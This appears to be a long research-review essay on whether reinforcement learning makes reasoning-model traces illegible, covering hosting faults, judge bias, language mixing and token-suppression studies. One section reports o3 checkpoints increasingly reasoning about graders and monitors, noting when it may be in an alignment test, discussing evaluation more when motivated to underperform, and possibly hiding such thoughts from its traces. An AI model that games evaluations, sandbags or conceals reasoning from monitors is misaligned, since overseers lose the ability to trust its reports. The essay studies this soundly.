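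Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible traces, though the final answers were always readable. DeepSeek-V3 almost never wrote illegible traces. Jose concluded that reinforcement learning probably caused the illegibility, because he believed DeepSeek had made R1 and R1-Zero from V3.

He also found that traces usually start out very legible and become much more likely to be illegible later on. Jose doubts that the models simply lose track in a long text, because a model's size had little to do with how illegible its traces were and because the models became perfectly coherent again when they wrote the answer. He suggests that a model begins with a strong learned preference for readable text, and that the text becomes less familiar to it with each further token. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can have a similar weakness, because it mostly affects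 the first few tokens of a reply.

The survey's comparison with V3 is weaker than it looks. R1-Zero and V3 both came from DeepSeek-V3-Base, but DeepSeek trained V3, the chat model without the quirks, partly by having it imitate well-written answers. V3 also was not trained to write very long traces, so if text decays late in a trace, V3 would have little chance to show the problem. Jose's chart marks Qwen3 as a special case because Alibaba twice had it imitate clean reasoning traces.

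### The same model on another server

A more basic objection is that the gibberish may not have come from R1 itself. Jose ran the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies that host open models, and different companies can set up the same model differently.

The blogger nostalgebraist had used R1 through the same service and found its traces long but fluent, even on hard questions. R1 is easy to set up wrongly, and a faulty copy sometimes produces what nostalgebraist calls "token soup", text that looks like words drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. Jose's worst examples looked like token soup, not like o3's traces, which overuse a small set of words.

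When nostalgebraist first raised this, Jose replied that he remembered some hosts returning readable traces, but that those hosts had labelled their copies of R1 as quantized. Quantizing means rounding a model's weights to save memory, which can make it slightly worse, so he had preferred other hosts. But his saved files showed that all the R1 requests had gone to a host called Targon, which was apparently also serving a quantized copy, rounded to 8 bits.

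nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, reran the experiment with Jose's own code, the same 100 questions, three attempts at each and the same judge. The only change was the host. Two companies still offered R1, and one of them, Azure, often returned an empty answer, apparently because the model had run out of room while reasoning. That left Novita, which also rounds to 8 bits.

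| Host | Average illegibility | Scores of 3 or more | Scores of 7 or more | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's run) | 4.31 | 79.3% | 20.3% | 40.3% |
| Novita (rerun) | 2.28 | 33% | 0% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5, and only three scored 5. The judge had mild complaints about those three, citing some faulty syntax, some repetition, and chemical notation that a layperson would struggle with. Jose's paper reports that 29.4% of R1's scores were 7 or above, but nostalgebraist could not get that figure from any of the saved files. The gap between the hosts is very large whether or not that figure is right.

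Targon's copy of R1 was probably damaged. On the questions where Targon's traces averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of its answers were wrong, against 48% of Novita's. The difference in readability alone would not show which host was at fault, since Novita might have been hiding something that R1 really does. The difference in accuracy makes that unlikely, unless Novita was secretly running a better model. DeepSeek's own service would be the best check on both hosts, but it no longer offers R1.

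Those questions were also hard for the healthy copy, which got 48% of them wrong against 28.8% overall. A faulty server could therefore produce two of the patterns Jose found, the decay late in the trace and the link with difficulty. Suppose a server derails the model once in every 10,000 tokens on average, and the model seldom recovers before its answer. A 2,000-token trace then goes wrong about 18% of the time, and a 10,000-token trace about 63% of the time. Hard questions draw longer traces, so they would show more gibberish, and most of it would come near the end. Nobody has measured such a rate, but both patterns could arise this way without any effect from training.

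A faulty server explains one finding less well. Jose found that the models always returned to readable text for their final answers, but according to nostalgebraist, token soup can spoil those too. Answers are much shorter than traces, so a faulty server has fewer chances to corrupt them, but that doesn't explain why a model already writing gibberish would recover exactly when the answer began.

In his reply, Jose called the rerun "pretty convincing" and accepted that his paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. He said he should have compared the hosts' accuracy before trusting any of them. He thinks his results for QwQ, the model he used to test whether illegible text helps, depend less on the host, but he isn't confident.

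A second rerun, described in *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026), supports both parts of this. R1 run through Novita again produced no gibberish, and its worst trace again scored 5. That trace is long and indecisive chemistry in ordinary English. R1 reaches its answer early, then spends most of the trace going back and forth over whether the question asks for the molecule's three-dimensional arrangement. GPT-4o gave Jose's original traces largely the same scores as before, so it had not become more lenient. With QwQ, however, the rerun produced traces about as illegible as Jose's, and possibly worse.

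### What the judge counts as unreadable

QwQ's high scores depend on GPT-4o's scoring, and GPT-4o does not score text very well. When other models scored the same QwQ traces with the same instructions, their scores differed considerably from GPT-4o's and from one another's.

Part of the trouble is that QwQ often switches to Chinese while it reasons. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports a check in which GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of the judge, translated a random sample of the foreign passages and decided whether they made sense in context. Nearly all did. Yet traces with more than 100 Chinese characters were much more likely to get a high illegibility score, and the judge mentioned the language change more often when it gave such scores. A reader who knows English and Chinese would have no trouble with most of this text.

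The judge also seems to penalize hesitation. It tended to rate traces full of "wait", "hmm" and "maybe I" as less legible, and when it rated a trace as hard to read, its explanation often mentioned confusion or backtracking. Repetition had no clear link with the score. Jose had heard others complain that the judge gave bad marks to reasoning that was merely hard to follow.

These are correlations, and long traces contain more Chinese, more hesitation and perhaps more real gibberish than short ones, so the search did not show that Chinese by itself raises the score. An easy test would be to translate the Chinese passages into English, leave everything else unchanged, and have the judge score both versions.

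If the judge does react this way, its score combines language mixing, tics such as "wait" and text that really is unreadable. This matters most for R1-Zero, because DeepSeek found that "wait" became far more common during its training, and other researchers have found that outcome-only training makes language mixing more common. R1-Zero's illegibility score could therefore rise even if a bilingual reader could follow every sentence.

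R1-Zero's true score is unsettled. In the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*, nostalgebraist pointed out that Jose's paper gives R1-Zero an average of 4.59, barely higher than R1's 4.30. DeepSeek added several kinds of training to make R1 more readable, so either that training achieved almost nothing or the scores are unreliable. R1's score has since turned out to be about two points too high. R1-Zero's may be inflated too, but by April 2026 no company still offered the model, so repeating the test would mean running the model on one's own machines. Schoen replied that DeepSeek had reported poor readability in R1-Zero. DeepSeek gave no numbers, but its report is better evidence than Jose's survey because it ran its own model and had no reason to exaggerate the fault.

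Legibility can also be measured without an AI judge. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave a much weaker model longer and longer portions of a strong model's trace, checked whether it could finish the problem from each one, and averaged its accuracy over all of them. Their collection covered more than 84,000 traces by 12 open models on maths, science and law-school logic questions. By this measure, an updated version of R1 ranked third and QwQ fourth.

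A model with only about a billion weights would get little help from gibberish, so these rankings make it unlikely that R1 and QwQ write it most of the time. The rankings are weaker evidence about the worst cases. Roytburg and colleagues kept only problems that all the strong models had solved, which removes the hard questions on which Jose found the most illegible text. Their measure also rewards a model for spelling out its steps. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which writes short and tidy traces, came near the bottom, so a low ranking doesn't necessarily mean that a model's traces are unreadable.

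Only one small result from the survey holds up. In two separate runs, QwQ wrote some badly garbled traces on hard science questions, while V3 and a properly hosted R1 wrote almost none. This doesn't show how outcome-only training affected any of them, because R1 also had human-edited examples to imitate and a reward for keeping to one language, and the survey did not include the model from which Alibaba made QwQ.

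### Watching one model change

OpenAI can make the comparison that outsiders can't because it keeps checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training. For OpenAI's March 2026 post on how o3 reasons about oversight, researchers ran checkpoints from a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed only to make the model more capable and came before any safety training. They looked for metagaming, their term for reasoning about how someone outside the scenario might grade or monitor the model's work.

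This became more common as training went on, both in alignment tests and in hard engineering tasks. A narrower measure, how often o3 remarked that it might be in an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% of attempts at such tests. OpenAI had not used alignment tests in this stretch of training, so o3 did not learn the remark by being trained on them. The rate stayed at zero on the engineering tasks, so o3 was not simply making the remark on every task.

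R1-Zero's increasing use of "wait" is hard to interpret because its reasoning was also getting longer. o3's metagaming does not have this problem. In one test, where o3 records readings that exceed a permitted limit and is under pressure to falsify them, the share of attempts that mentioned oversight rose steadily while its reasoning stayed about the same length.

"Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly referred to outside checkers over the same stretch of training. This is the best evidence that a word's use can drift during reinforcement learning, because it comes from a single training run of one model, before safety training.

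Still, the share of uses of "scoreboard" that refer to an outside grader can rise in two ways. o3 may have given the word a new meaning, or it may always have been willing to use it that way and now have more occasions to. Suppose that, in every million tokens, a model mentions real scoreboards 10 times and an outside grader 100 times, and calls the grader a "scoreboard" in one case out of 100. One use of the word in 11 then has the odd meaning. If training makes the model mention graders 9,000 times instead, the odd uses rise to 90, or 90% of the total, even though the model still calls a grader a "scoreboard" one time in 100. Distinguishing the two explanations would require looking only at the places where o3 mentions a grader and checking whether it says "scoreboard" there increasingly often.

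The distinction matters because OpenAI's researchers call reasoning about oversight "convergently useful", meaning that many kinds of task would teach a model to do it because it helps. A model that asks itself which hidden tests will run on its code is more likely to write code that passes them. If so, this reasoning is helpful text, and training should make it more common. The particular words a model uses for it may be only accompanying text, which becomes more common because the reasoning does.

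One of their experiments supports the idea that the reasoning responds to incentives. They told o3 that it was being evaluated and that its score would decide whether OpenAI released it. In one version a high score would block the release, and in the other a low score would. As training went on, o3 increasingly talked about being evaluated in the first version, where it had a reason to underperform, but not in the second. If the habit came only from drift, it should have grown in both versions.

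The post doesn't show that thinking about the grader raised o3's reward, though. Successful cheating stayed very rare throughout this stretch of training, so the reasoning didn't help o3 in that way. When the researchers asked it afterwards, o3 also wasn't much better at telling real tasks from tests, but it seems to have become more inclined to bring the subject up.

Later training changed the picture again, in both directions. The table shows how often o3 reasoned about oversight in three of the tests.

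| Test | End of the capabilities training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying readings under pressure | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| An impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Underperforming to avoid consequences | 23.5% | 54.5% |

Someone who compared only the released o3 with its base model would attribute the sum of two very different effects to outcome-only training. The fall in the first row could mean that o3 stopped thinking about oversight or only that it stopped writing those thoughts down. OpenAI says it is still trying to find out which.

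The same problem affects o3's most famous habit, its loops. In the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*, Schoen said that he and his colleagues connected the loops with o3's safety training only after they had published their first paper on its traces. In that training, OpenAI had the model imitate chosen traces. The link surprised him, because one would expect imitation to make traces tidier. His account rests on what he has seen of OpenAI's checkpoints. The OpenAI post supports it only partly, with full traces from before safety training that are terse and odd but don't get stuck. If he is right, o3's loops are not evidence that outcome-only training makes loops common, though the repeated words may have appeared less often before safety training.

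Schoen thinks that outcome-only training causes semantic drift unless the developer does something to stop it. nostalgebraist asked him what evidence could count against that view. Strange writing supports it, and Schoen can explain clear writing by saying that the developer may have secretly trained the traces. R1 had already been used in both ways. It was first an example of illegible reasoning, and after nostalgebraist reported that its traces were clear, it became an example of a model that DeepSeek had cleaned up.

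That is a fair complaint about arguments from finished models, and probably no one can answer it without knowing what each company did. It doesn't apply to the o3 checkpoints, because that change happened within a single training run. However, those checkpoints all come from one company. OpenAI says its more recent runs also show an increase in reasoning about oversight, but it has published a detailed study only of o3. 1a3orn accepts that models may give words like "watchers" slightly more specialised meanings, but thinks this falls far short of a new language. Schoen replied that the changes at OpenAI went well beyond such small shifts in meaning.

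### Gibberish that fell and then rose

Meta is the other developer to describe how a quirk changed within one run. The gibberish in *CWM* first declined and later grew, which shows that outcome-only training can reinforce text it first discouraged.

It also shows how a before-and-after count can mislead. Suppose gibberish appeared in 2% of attempts at the start, fell to 0.5% and then rose back to 2%. Comparing the first and last checkpoints would show no change, although training had changed the rate substantially in both directions. A developer who stopped in the middle would report that outcome-only training reduces gibberish, and one who continued would report the opposite. Most of what outsiders know about other models comes from a single point in training.

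Meta's rule of discarding attempts that contain rare and very unlikely tokens makes sense for token soup, which consists of such tokens, and it doesn't require anyone to judge whether a trace is readable. The rule wouldn't catch "watchers", which is a fairly common English word and becomes quite likely once the model uses it habitually. The rule also has to be in force before a habit develops, because a strange token passes the test once training has raised its probability from one in a million to one in a hundred.

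Anyone with enough computing power could check some of this, because Meta released the 32-billion-weight model in three versions. One was saved after a middle stage of training on records of running programs, one after supervised fine-tuning, and one after reinforcement learning. Comparing these versions is much closer to what Jose needed than comparing R1 with V3. Giving all three the same questions would show whether tics and language mixing rose along with the gibberish. The last version presumably benefited from Meta's filter, so it would understate how much gibberish reinforcement learning produces when nobody intervenes.

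### Forcing the effect in small models

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* tried to make models write illegibly, to see which pressures would do it. It used two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, that had learned from R1's traces. Both were trained with GRPO on maths problems, usually with five attempts at each question.

Raising the sampling temperature had the largest effect. Nonsense appeared in the school-maths traces with a temperature of 1.5 combined with the bonus for unpredictable text. At 1.3, or without the bonus, the researchers saw little or none.

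A simple calculation may explain why the temperature matters so much. Suppose that at some point one token is nearly certain, and 50,000 others are each a hundred-millionth as likely. At a temperature of 1, the chance of drawing any of the others is about 0.05%. At 1.3 it is about 3.4%, and at 1.5 it is about 19%, so nearly one token in five would be junk. At 1.5, almost every attempt contains nonsense, including all the correct ones, so training can only reinforce attempts in which the model continued despite the nonsense. A faulty server that disturbs the probabilities could produce similar text, which may be why Jose's worst examples from R1 resemble these traces.

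The habit can persist after the temperature is lowered. The researchers trained the smaller model at a temperature of 1.5 on about 64,000 harder problems, this time without any bonus, and it still occasionally wrote nonsense when they sampled from it at 1. A second copy trained at 1 served as a control. Among wrong answers, however, the control's traces scored as less readable than the other model's, and the researchers don't know why. The readability scores came from another AI judge, Grok 4 Fast, which was instructed to take the use of English into account.

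Temperature also controlled the long tails of repeated symbols that models wrote when the researchers rewarded them for moving away from the reference model. When the researchers sampled at 0.3 during training, the models' output often stayed fully readable through two passes over the data, even with this reward. The researchers think a model needs some randomness to produce nonsense by chance before any reward can encourage it.

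The third pressure, a token budget, did not make models compress their reasoning into a dense private shorthand, as had been hoped. A right answer earned 1 point, less a penalty that grew with the distance between the trace's length and a target stated in the question. With budgets of 10 and 500 tokens mixed together, the larger model cut its answers to the 10-token questions to about 270 tokens and lost little accuracy (86.5%, against 88.8% with the 500-token budget). With a budget of 50 on every question, it learned over about 30,000 examples to write filler of exactly the right length. Asked by how many metres one runner beats another, it wrote that the speeds "are known" and that the difference in times "is known", then gave the wrong answer, 14.

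A gentler version shrank the budget gradually and allowed some leeway around it. Traces fell to about 180 tokens, and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The remaining reasoning was sometimes muddled but generally readable, which the researchers find somewhat reassuring because many companies now train with token budgets.

It is doubtful how far these results apply to R1-Zero or o3. The researchers call the high temperature somewhat unrealistic and note that it damages the final answers as well as the traces, whereas the quirks of large models mostly leave the answers intact. They also say that developers using GRPO don't normally add a bonus for unpredictable text. DeepSeek sampled at a temperature of 1 when it trained R1-Zero. The runs were also short: at 128 questions a step, 64,000 problems come to about 500 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, so a habit that needs thousands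 of steps to develop would not have appeared. The starting models had already learned from R1, so none of the experiments applied outcome-only training directly to a base model.

The closest example to a realistic case comes from a comment on the post. A reader trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to forecast real events. The task was too hard for the model, so its traces kept shrinking, and the reader added a penalty for traces outside a set length range. With a target of 600 tokens, give or take 400, the traces stayed normal. At 1,000, give or take 200, the model drifted into sentences that sounded like analysis but meant almost nothing. At around 1,600, roughly the original trace length, it wrote complete gibberish, and did so sooner at higher temperatures. The model apparently ran out of useful reasoning and filled the remaining length with text that didn't harm its forecasts. The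 reader had deleted the logs and kept only one example.

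## Whether removing the quirks costs accuracy

To test whether a quirk helps, researchers either block certain tokens while a trained model is writing, or cut up a trace it has already written and ask it for an answer. Both methods put the model in a situation it never met in training, so accuracy may fall only because the situation is unfamiliar. If accuracy holds up, the result is easier to interpret, because the model stayed accurate despite the disruption.

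### Which models mix languages

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used maths problems in both English and Chinese. They counted a switch wherever the text changed language, ignoring formulas. The table shows how often models switched at least once when answering the Chinese version of MATH500, a set of 500 school and early university problems.

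| Model | Training | Answers with a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Base model | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation and human preferences | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Outcome rewards added | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Outcome rewards added, later release | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Base model | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Imitation and human preferences | 8.4% |
| R1-Zero | Outcome rewards only | 10.9% |
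| R1 | Several stages, including outcome rewards | 27.1% |

On English problems, almost no model switched languages. Li and colleagues conclude that training with outcome rewards is the critical stage for language mixing. The Qwen results in the table fit this well, but the DeepSeek results fit badly, since R1-Zero mixes less than its own base model and less than R1, which was rewarded for keeping to one language. Li and colleagues discount the base model because it tended to ramble irrelevantly. They also suggest that always taking the most likely token hid some of R1-Zero's mixing. This setting would remove many foreign words if they often begin as unlikely samples, as DeepSeek-AI's experience with V3.2 suggests. Li and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary, since most of these models went through other training stages too.

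They also examined checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was trained on R1's traces and then with GRPO. The problems were in English.

| Training step | Responses that mix languages | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
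| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | – |

Mixed responses scored higher up to step 800, and Li and colleagues argue that GRPO therefore reinforced them. But GRPO compares attempts at the same question, while the table's scores seem to be averaged over all the responses. If the model mixed languages more on problems it found easy, mixed responses would score higher even if mixing had no effect. The percentages are consistent with 128 responses per checkpoint, so the reversal at step 1,200 would involve only 18 single-language responses. Every response to an English problem ended up mixed, but the other models that imitated R1 never switched languages on English problems, so this mixing may be peculiar to one small model.

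### Forbidding a language

To test whether mixing languages helps, Li and colleagues used constrained decoding, which sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero before drawing each token and scales up the rest. Suppose a model halfway through a Chinese derivation gives 60% probability to the English word "similar", 30% to its Chinese equivalent 相似 and 10% to other Chinese words. With English forbidden, 相似 rises to 75% and the other Chinese words to 25%. The model's weights stay the same, but it has to continue from a word it would usually not have produced.

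Researchers forced QwQ-32B-Preview, which mixed languages more than any other model in their table, to answer Chinese MATH500 problems entirely in Chinese. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 problems out of 500. A drop this large would very rarely occur by chance (p = 0.0017). On 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, however, the model did better when restricted to Chinese.

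The scores on English questions suggest an explanation for both results. Without any constraint, QwQ-32B-Preview got 92.6% of MATH500 right in English and 90.6% in Chinese. The gap was much wider on the 2024 AIME, where it solved 16 of 30 problems in English and 11 in Chinese. Since the model hardly ever mixes languages when the question is in English, it did best on these tests while reasoning almost purely in English. Forbidding English on a Chinese maths problem therefore takes away its stronger language. On the entrance exam questions, the model was stronger in Chinese (87.7% against 84.3%), so the constraint kept it from drifting into its weaker language. The 5.6-point drop may therefore come more from losing English than from losing the ability to mix languages.

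Li and colleagues trained a probe, a small network that reads the model's internal state and predicts whether switching languages at that point would help. To collect examples, they had the model finish the same problem with and without a language switch and compared the answers. The model made some of these switches itself, and the researchers forced others at points where it could plausibly have continued in either language.

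Of the 2,670 language switches tested on the entrance exam questions, 2,020 made no difference to whether the answer was right, 382 turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 268 did the reverse. The switches helped slightly more often than they hurt, but changing any single word can change the rest of a long derivation. Swapping in a synonym from the same language at the same places would show how many answers flip just because a word changed.

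When the probe decided which switches to block and which to force, accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on the entrance exam questions. On the exam questions, two thirds of its interventions promoted English, even though Chinese was the stronger language there. This is the study's best evidence that well-placed switches help, but the gains are small. Each exam test used a fifth of the 118 problems, so 2.92 points is less than one extra problem per test, and the spread across the five tests was 2.12 points. On the 2024 AIME, a probe trained on the exam questions raised the score by one problem out of 30, and a probe trained on MATH500 did not raise it.

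### Forbidding a script

Two months earlier, *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) had looked at more languages. Many languages share letters, which makes it hard to forbid just one, so the researchers forbade whole scripts during the reasoning and left the final answer unrestricted. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The three models, with 14, 32 and 70 billion weights, had learned to reason by imitating R1's traces. The table shows their average accuracy (Han script means Chinese characters).

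| Language of the puzzle | No constraint | Own script only | Latin script only | Han script only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% |
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% |

Restricting the model to the language's own script lowered accuracy by at most one point in English, French and Chinese, but caused a severe drop in Hindi. The best Hindi result, 59%, came from allowing only Latin script, compared with 49% for Latin and Hindi script together. Allowing two scripts rarely beat the best single one. The main exception is the 32-billion-weight model on Arabic puzzles, which reached 81% with Arabic and Han script, compared with 49% with Latin alone. The other two models showed no comparable gain.

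The researchers also converted the models' intermediate layers into words. On Hindi puzzles, Latin script dominated these layers in the largest model, and Hindi script appeared only in the last few. A model that must write in Hindi may therefore have to translate each step from something closer to English. Its mixed traces look like a partial shift towards the language it handles best, which the Latin-only constraint completes. Mixing also increased with puzzle difficulty, as expected if the shift is strongest where the model struggles.

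The models learned to mix languages at least partly by imitation, which limits what the study can show about outcome-only training. The researchers left out R1-Zero for lack of resources. By their measure, the largest model mixed languages about three times as much as the model it started from. Restricting which scripts a model can use also can't stop it from mixing English with French or Spanish, since all three use the Latin script.

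### Switching often and mixing evenly

Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, studied how models switch languages when nothing forbids it. They collected about 7,000 traces from 15 models, with questions in 18 languages, and measured the density of switching as the chance that a token is in a different language from the previous token. After they adjusted for the model, the language and the difficulty of the question, density had no significant effect on accuracy. Accuracy was higher when the switched words had the right meaning, and lower when the switching read more smoothly.

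Their second, larger analysis gave a different result. It covered 80,532 answers in seven languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, from three models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them. Dense switching was associated with wrong answers, while an even balance of languages was associated with right ones. Both can be true because density and balance are separate measures. A 1,000-token trace that is English for the first half and Hindi for the second is evenly balanced but switches only once, a density of 0.1%. A trace that alternates between the two every ten tokens is just as balanced but has a density of about 10%.

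The strongest pattern again involved English. Answers with mostly English reasoning had about 1.5 times the odds of being right, compared with answers reasoned mostly in the language of the question. For a question with a 50% chance of success, that means a rise to about 61%.

These are correlations, and a model may switch languages more because it is struggling. Lin and Jurgens also fine-tuned models on different kinds of text to see how each affected switching. Fine-tuning on translation into English, with no reasoning in the data, shifted switching most broadly towards the patterns that correlated with correct answers. It also raised accuracy by 1.7 points in four languages with little training data. But translation practice should also help a model understand the question, so the change in switching may not have caused the gain.

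### Why the language results differ

The results of the two experiments that forbade languages differ most clearly on Chinese questions, where keeping to Chinese lowered accuracy by 5.6 points for QwQ-32B-Preview but by only one for the models that imitated R1. Part of the gap probably arises because QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages more often, switching in 77% of its Chinese answers, compared with 21% and 24% for the two R1 imitators that Li and colleagues measured. The tasks also differ, since mathematics has many technical terms that the model may know better in English, such as "polynomial long division", while a puzzle about liars needs few technical terms.

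A constraint can also remove more than the researcher intends. QwQ-32B-Preview often ends a Chinese trace with the English words "Final Answer", and it uses English phrases such as "wait a minute" to begin a check. Forbidding English removes these phrases along with the English mathematical vocabulary. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a hard constraint may lower accuracy by itself.

None of this evidence comes from R1-Zero, the model in which DeepSeek described language mixing. The closest case is the English row of the puzzle table, where forbidding Chinese characters lowered accuracy by one point in models that seldom wrote them. That suggests stray Chinese in English reasoning has little effect on accuracy. Mixing clearly matters only when the question is in one language and the model reasons better in another. DeepSeek did report that rewarding R1 for keeping to one language lowered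 its performance, but that reward changed the model during training, whereas forbidding characters constrains a finished model without changing it.

### Cutting traces where they turn illegible

Gibberish is harder to ban than a script because it has no alphabet of its own, so in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose cut it out of finished traces instead. He removed everything in QwQ's traces from the point where 5,000-character chunks began to score 6 or more for illegibility. He then gave QwQ the remaining text as if it had just written it and asked for an immediate answer. The number of wrong answers rose by 36%, so 50 wrong answers with the full traces would become 68 with the shortened ones.

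Jose concluded that the illegible text is useful to the model. One commenter objected that the cut also removes any sensible reasoning that comes later. A trace might contain a few lines of "marinade", then become readable again and reach the answer near the end. Cutting everything after the first "marinade" would then lower accuracy even if the nonsense did nothing. A trace usually has five to ten chunks, so losing the last three could mean losing a third of the reasoning. Jose repeated the test with 500-character chunks, in case the large chunks had included readable text, and got similar results. Smaller chunks reduce the loss of readable text inside the first bad chunk, but the cut still removes any readable text after it.

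The cut also put QwQ in an unfamiliar situation. It had to answer immediately, sometimes from the middle of a sentence, because when Jose let it continue reasoning, it often wrote at least as much text again. The cut also depended on a judge whose illegibility scores tend to rise with Chinese text and with hesitation, so Jose probably removed some sensible Chinese. A simple control would cut readable traces at matching points and ask for an answer in the same way. If wrong answers rose by a third there too, illegibility would not explain the increase.

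In his other test, Jose left the reasoning intact and had QwQ answer each question 100 times to check whether its more legible attempts were right more often. They were on some questions but not on others, and the correlation between legibility and correctness averaged 0.061, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation that small means legibility accounts for about 0.4% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeds. With 100 attempts, chance alone moves the correlation on a single question by about 0.1 in either direction, so the mix of positive and negative results is unsurprising.

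This test resembles outcome-only training more closely than the cut does, because it compares attempts at the same question. A correlation near zero means that such training would have done little to make QwQ more or less legible. Jose infers that illegible reasoning works about as well as legible reasoning. The imprecise judge weakens this conclusion, though, because random errors in the legibility scores push any correlation towards zero.

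A commenter who had rerun part of Jose's survey tried a third design. The commenter gave QwQ one of its own complete traces, had it answer several times, and compared its accuracy with its usual accuracy on that question. Traces with worse legibility scores led to more right answers, but the effect disappeared when the commenter controlled for trace length. Longer traces contain more reasoning and more illegible text, so the illegible text can appear to help when only the reasoning does.

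### Removing the odd text and retraining

If a model can get used to the shorter text, the confusion caused by cutting unreadable text from its reasoning traces is temporary. Biddulph therefore proposed retraining the model on the shortened traces before measuring its accuracy.

Editing the traces may itself lower performance. In an earlier experiment, according to Jose, models that learned from paraphrased traces lost about 3% to 4% of their performance, though the paraphrases kept the content. A loss of that size after deleting "illusions" would therefore be weak evidence that "illusions" mattered. To separate the effect of removing "illusions" from the effect of editing, a researcher could fine-tune one copy of the model on the original traces and another on traces with the same number of readable words deleted.

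Deciding what to delete is harder. The commenter who objected to Jose's cut suggested having a capable model remove only the words that look like nonsense. But when Jose asked a Claude model to explain one of the strange passages, it replied only that it was confused. He pointed out that even "watchers" looks like noise to anyone who hasn't read o3's other traces. A careless editor would delete such words along with the real nonsense, and accuracy could then fall because meaningful words were lost.

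### Reasoning without "wait"

Reflection words are much easier to remove, because a researcher can list them. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, had QwQ-32B answer the 2025 AIME 32 times and collected the 17 words that most often signalled a change of direction, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "maybe" and "check". They then found every token that contained one of these words, removed false matches such as "Ohio" for "oh", and prevented the model from generating the tokens that remained. The table shows the AIME results, averaged over five runs.

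| Model | AIME year | Accuracy, words allowed | Accuracy, words forbidden | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 2024 | 73.3% | 71.3% | −16% |
| QwQ-32B | 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 2024 | 70.0% | 69.3% | −26% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 2025 | 59.3% | 62.7% | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2024 | 81.3% | 83.3% | −16% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 66.7% | 64.4% | −14% |

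Accuracy rose in three comparisons and fell in three. Each score comes from 150 attempts (five runs of 30 problems), so a two-point difference is three attempts, well within the range of chance. The traces became 14% to 31% shorter, which may explain some of the accuracy gains, because the researchers counted an attempt as wrong if it reached 32,768 tokens before finishing.

For comparison, trying to make the models skip their reasoning entirely lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 66.7% to 40.0%. So on these tests the models need to reason at length but don't need this vocabulary to do it.

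Removing the words lowered the accuracy of two other models in all eight comparisons, which covered four tests of reasoning about images. Most of the losses were under three points, but Kimi-VL fell from 34.75% to 27.5% on a test called EMMA-mini, where its answers also became 60% shorter. The researchers describe the overall loss as modest. But losses in all eight are hard to attribute to chance, so the doubts were probably useful in some of these cases.

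Even with the words forbidden, the models went on checking their work. In one answer, Qwen3-32B rejected a solution that didn't satisfy the original equation, without writing "wait". Forbidding the word doesn't stop a model from reconsidering, so it tests only whether the word itself is necessary. This explains how "wait" can mark a useful moment and still be dispensable.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) lowered the probability of "wait", "hmm", "but" and a few other expressions without forbidding them outright. Accuracy on MATH500 barely changed at any level of difficulty, and responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. In the same study, inserting a single "wait" made further ones about 100 times as likely over the next 20 positions, so some of the waits in a string may result from the first.

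*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) studies cases where a model stops to check something and merely confirms it. The model usually gives "wait" a lower probability at the start of these checks than before other kinds of reflection, so that probability is a better guide to whether the word is useful than the word itself. Suppressing "wait" only where its probability was below about 0.3 shortened the answers without reducing accuracy.

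By contrast, Qian and colleagues found that accuracy on several maths tests fell significantly when they set the probability of the words from their information peaks to zero. Suppressing other words had little effect, which shows that the loss didn't come simply from interfering with the model.

The results most likely disagree because the studies banned different words. The peaks that Qian and colleagues found included "So", which often introduces a conclusion and is not on the list that Wang, Feng and colleagues used. A model can check its work without writing "wait", but it may reason less coherently if it can't use its usual words for drawing a conclusion. The studies also used different models and banned different numbers of words, so this explanation needs a direct test that bans each list in turn on the same models.

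### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

All these tests begin with someone deciding which text looks useless. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) examined how good such decisions are. They split traces into steps at blank lines, had the model continue 50 times from the end of each step, and measured the share of continuations that reached the same final answer as the original trace. They call the change in this share from before a step to after it the step's advantage. A step that raises the share from 52% to 94% matters a great deal. In GRPO, the advantage belongs to a whole attempt instead.

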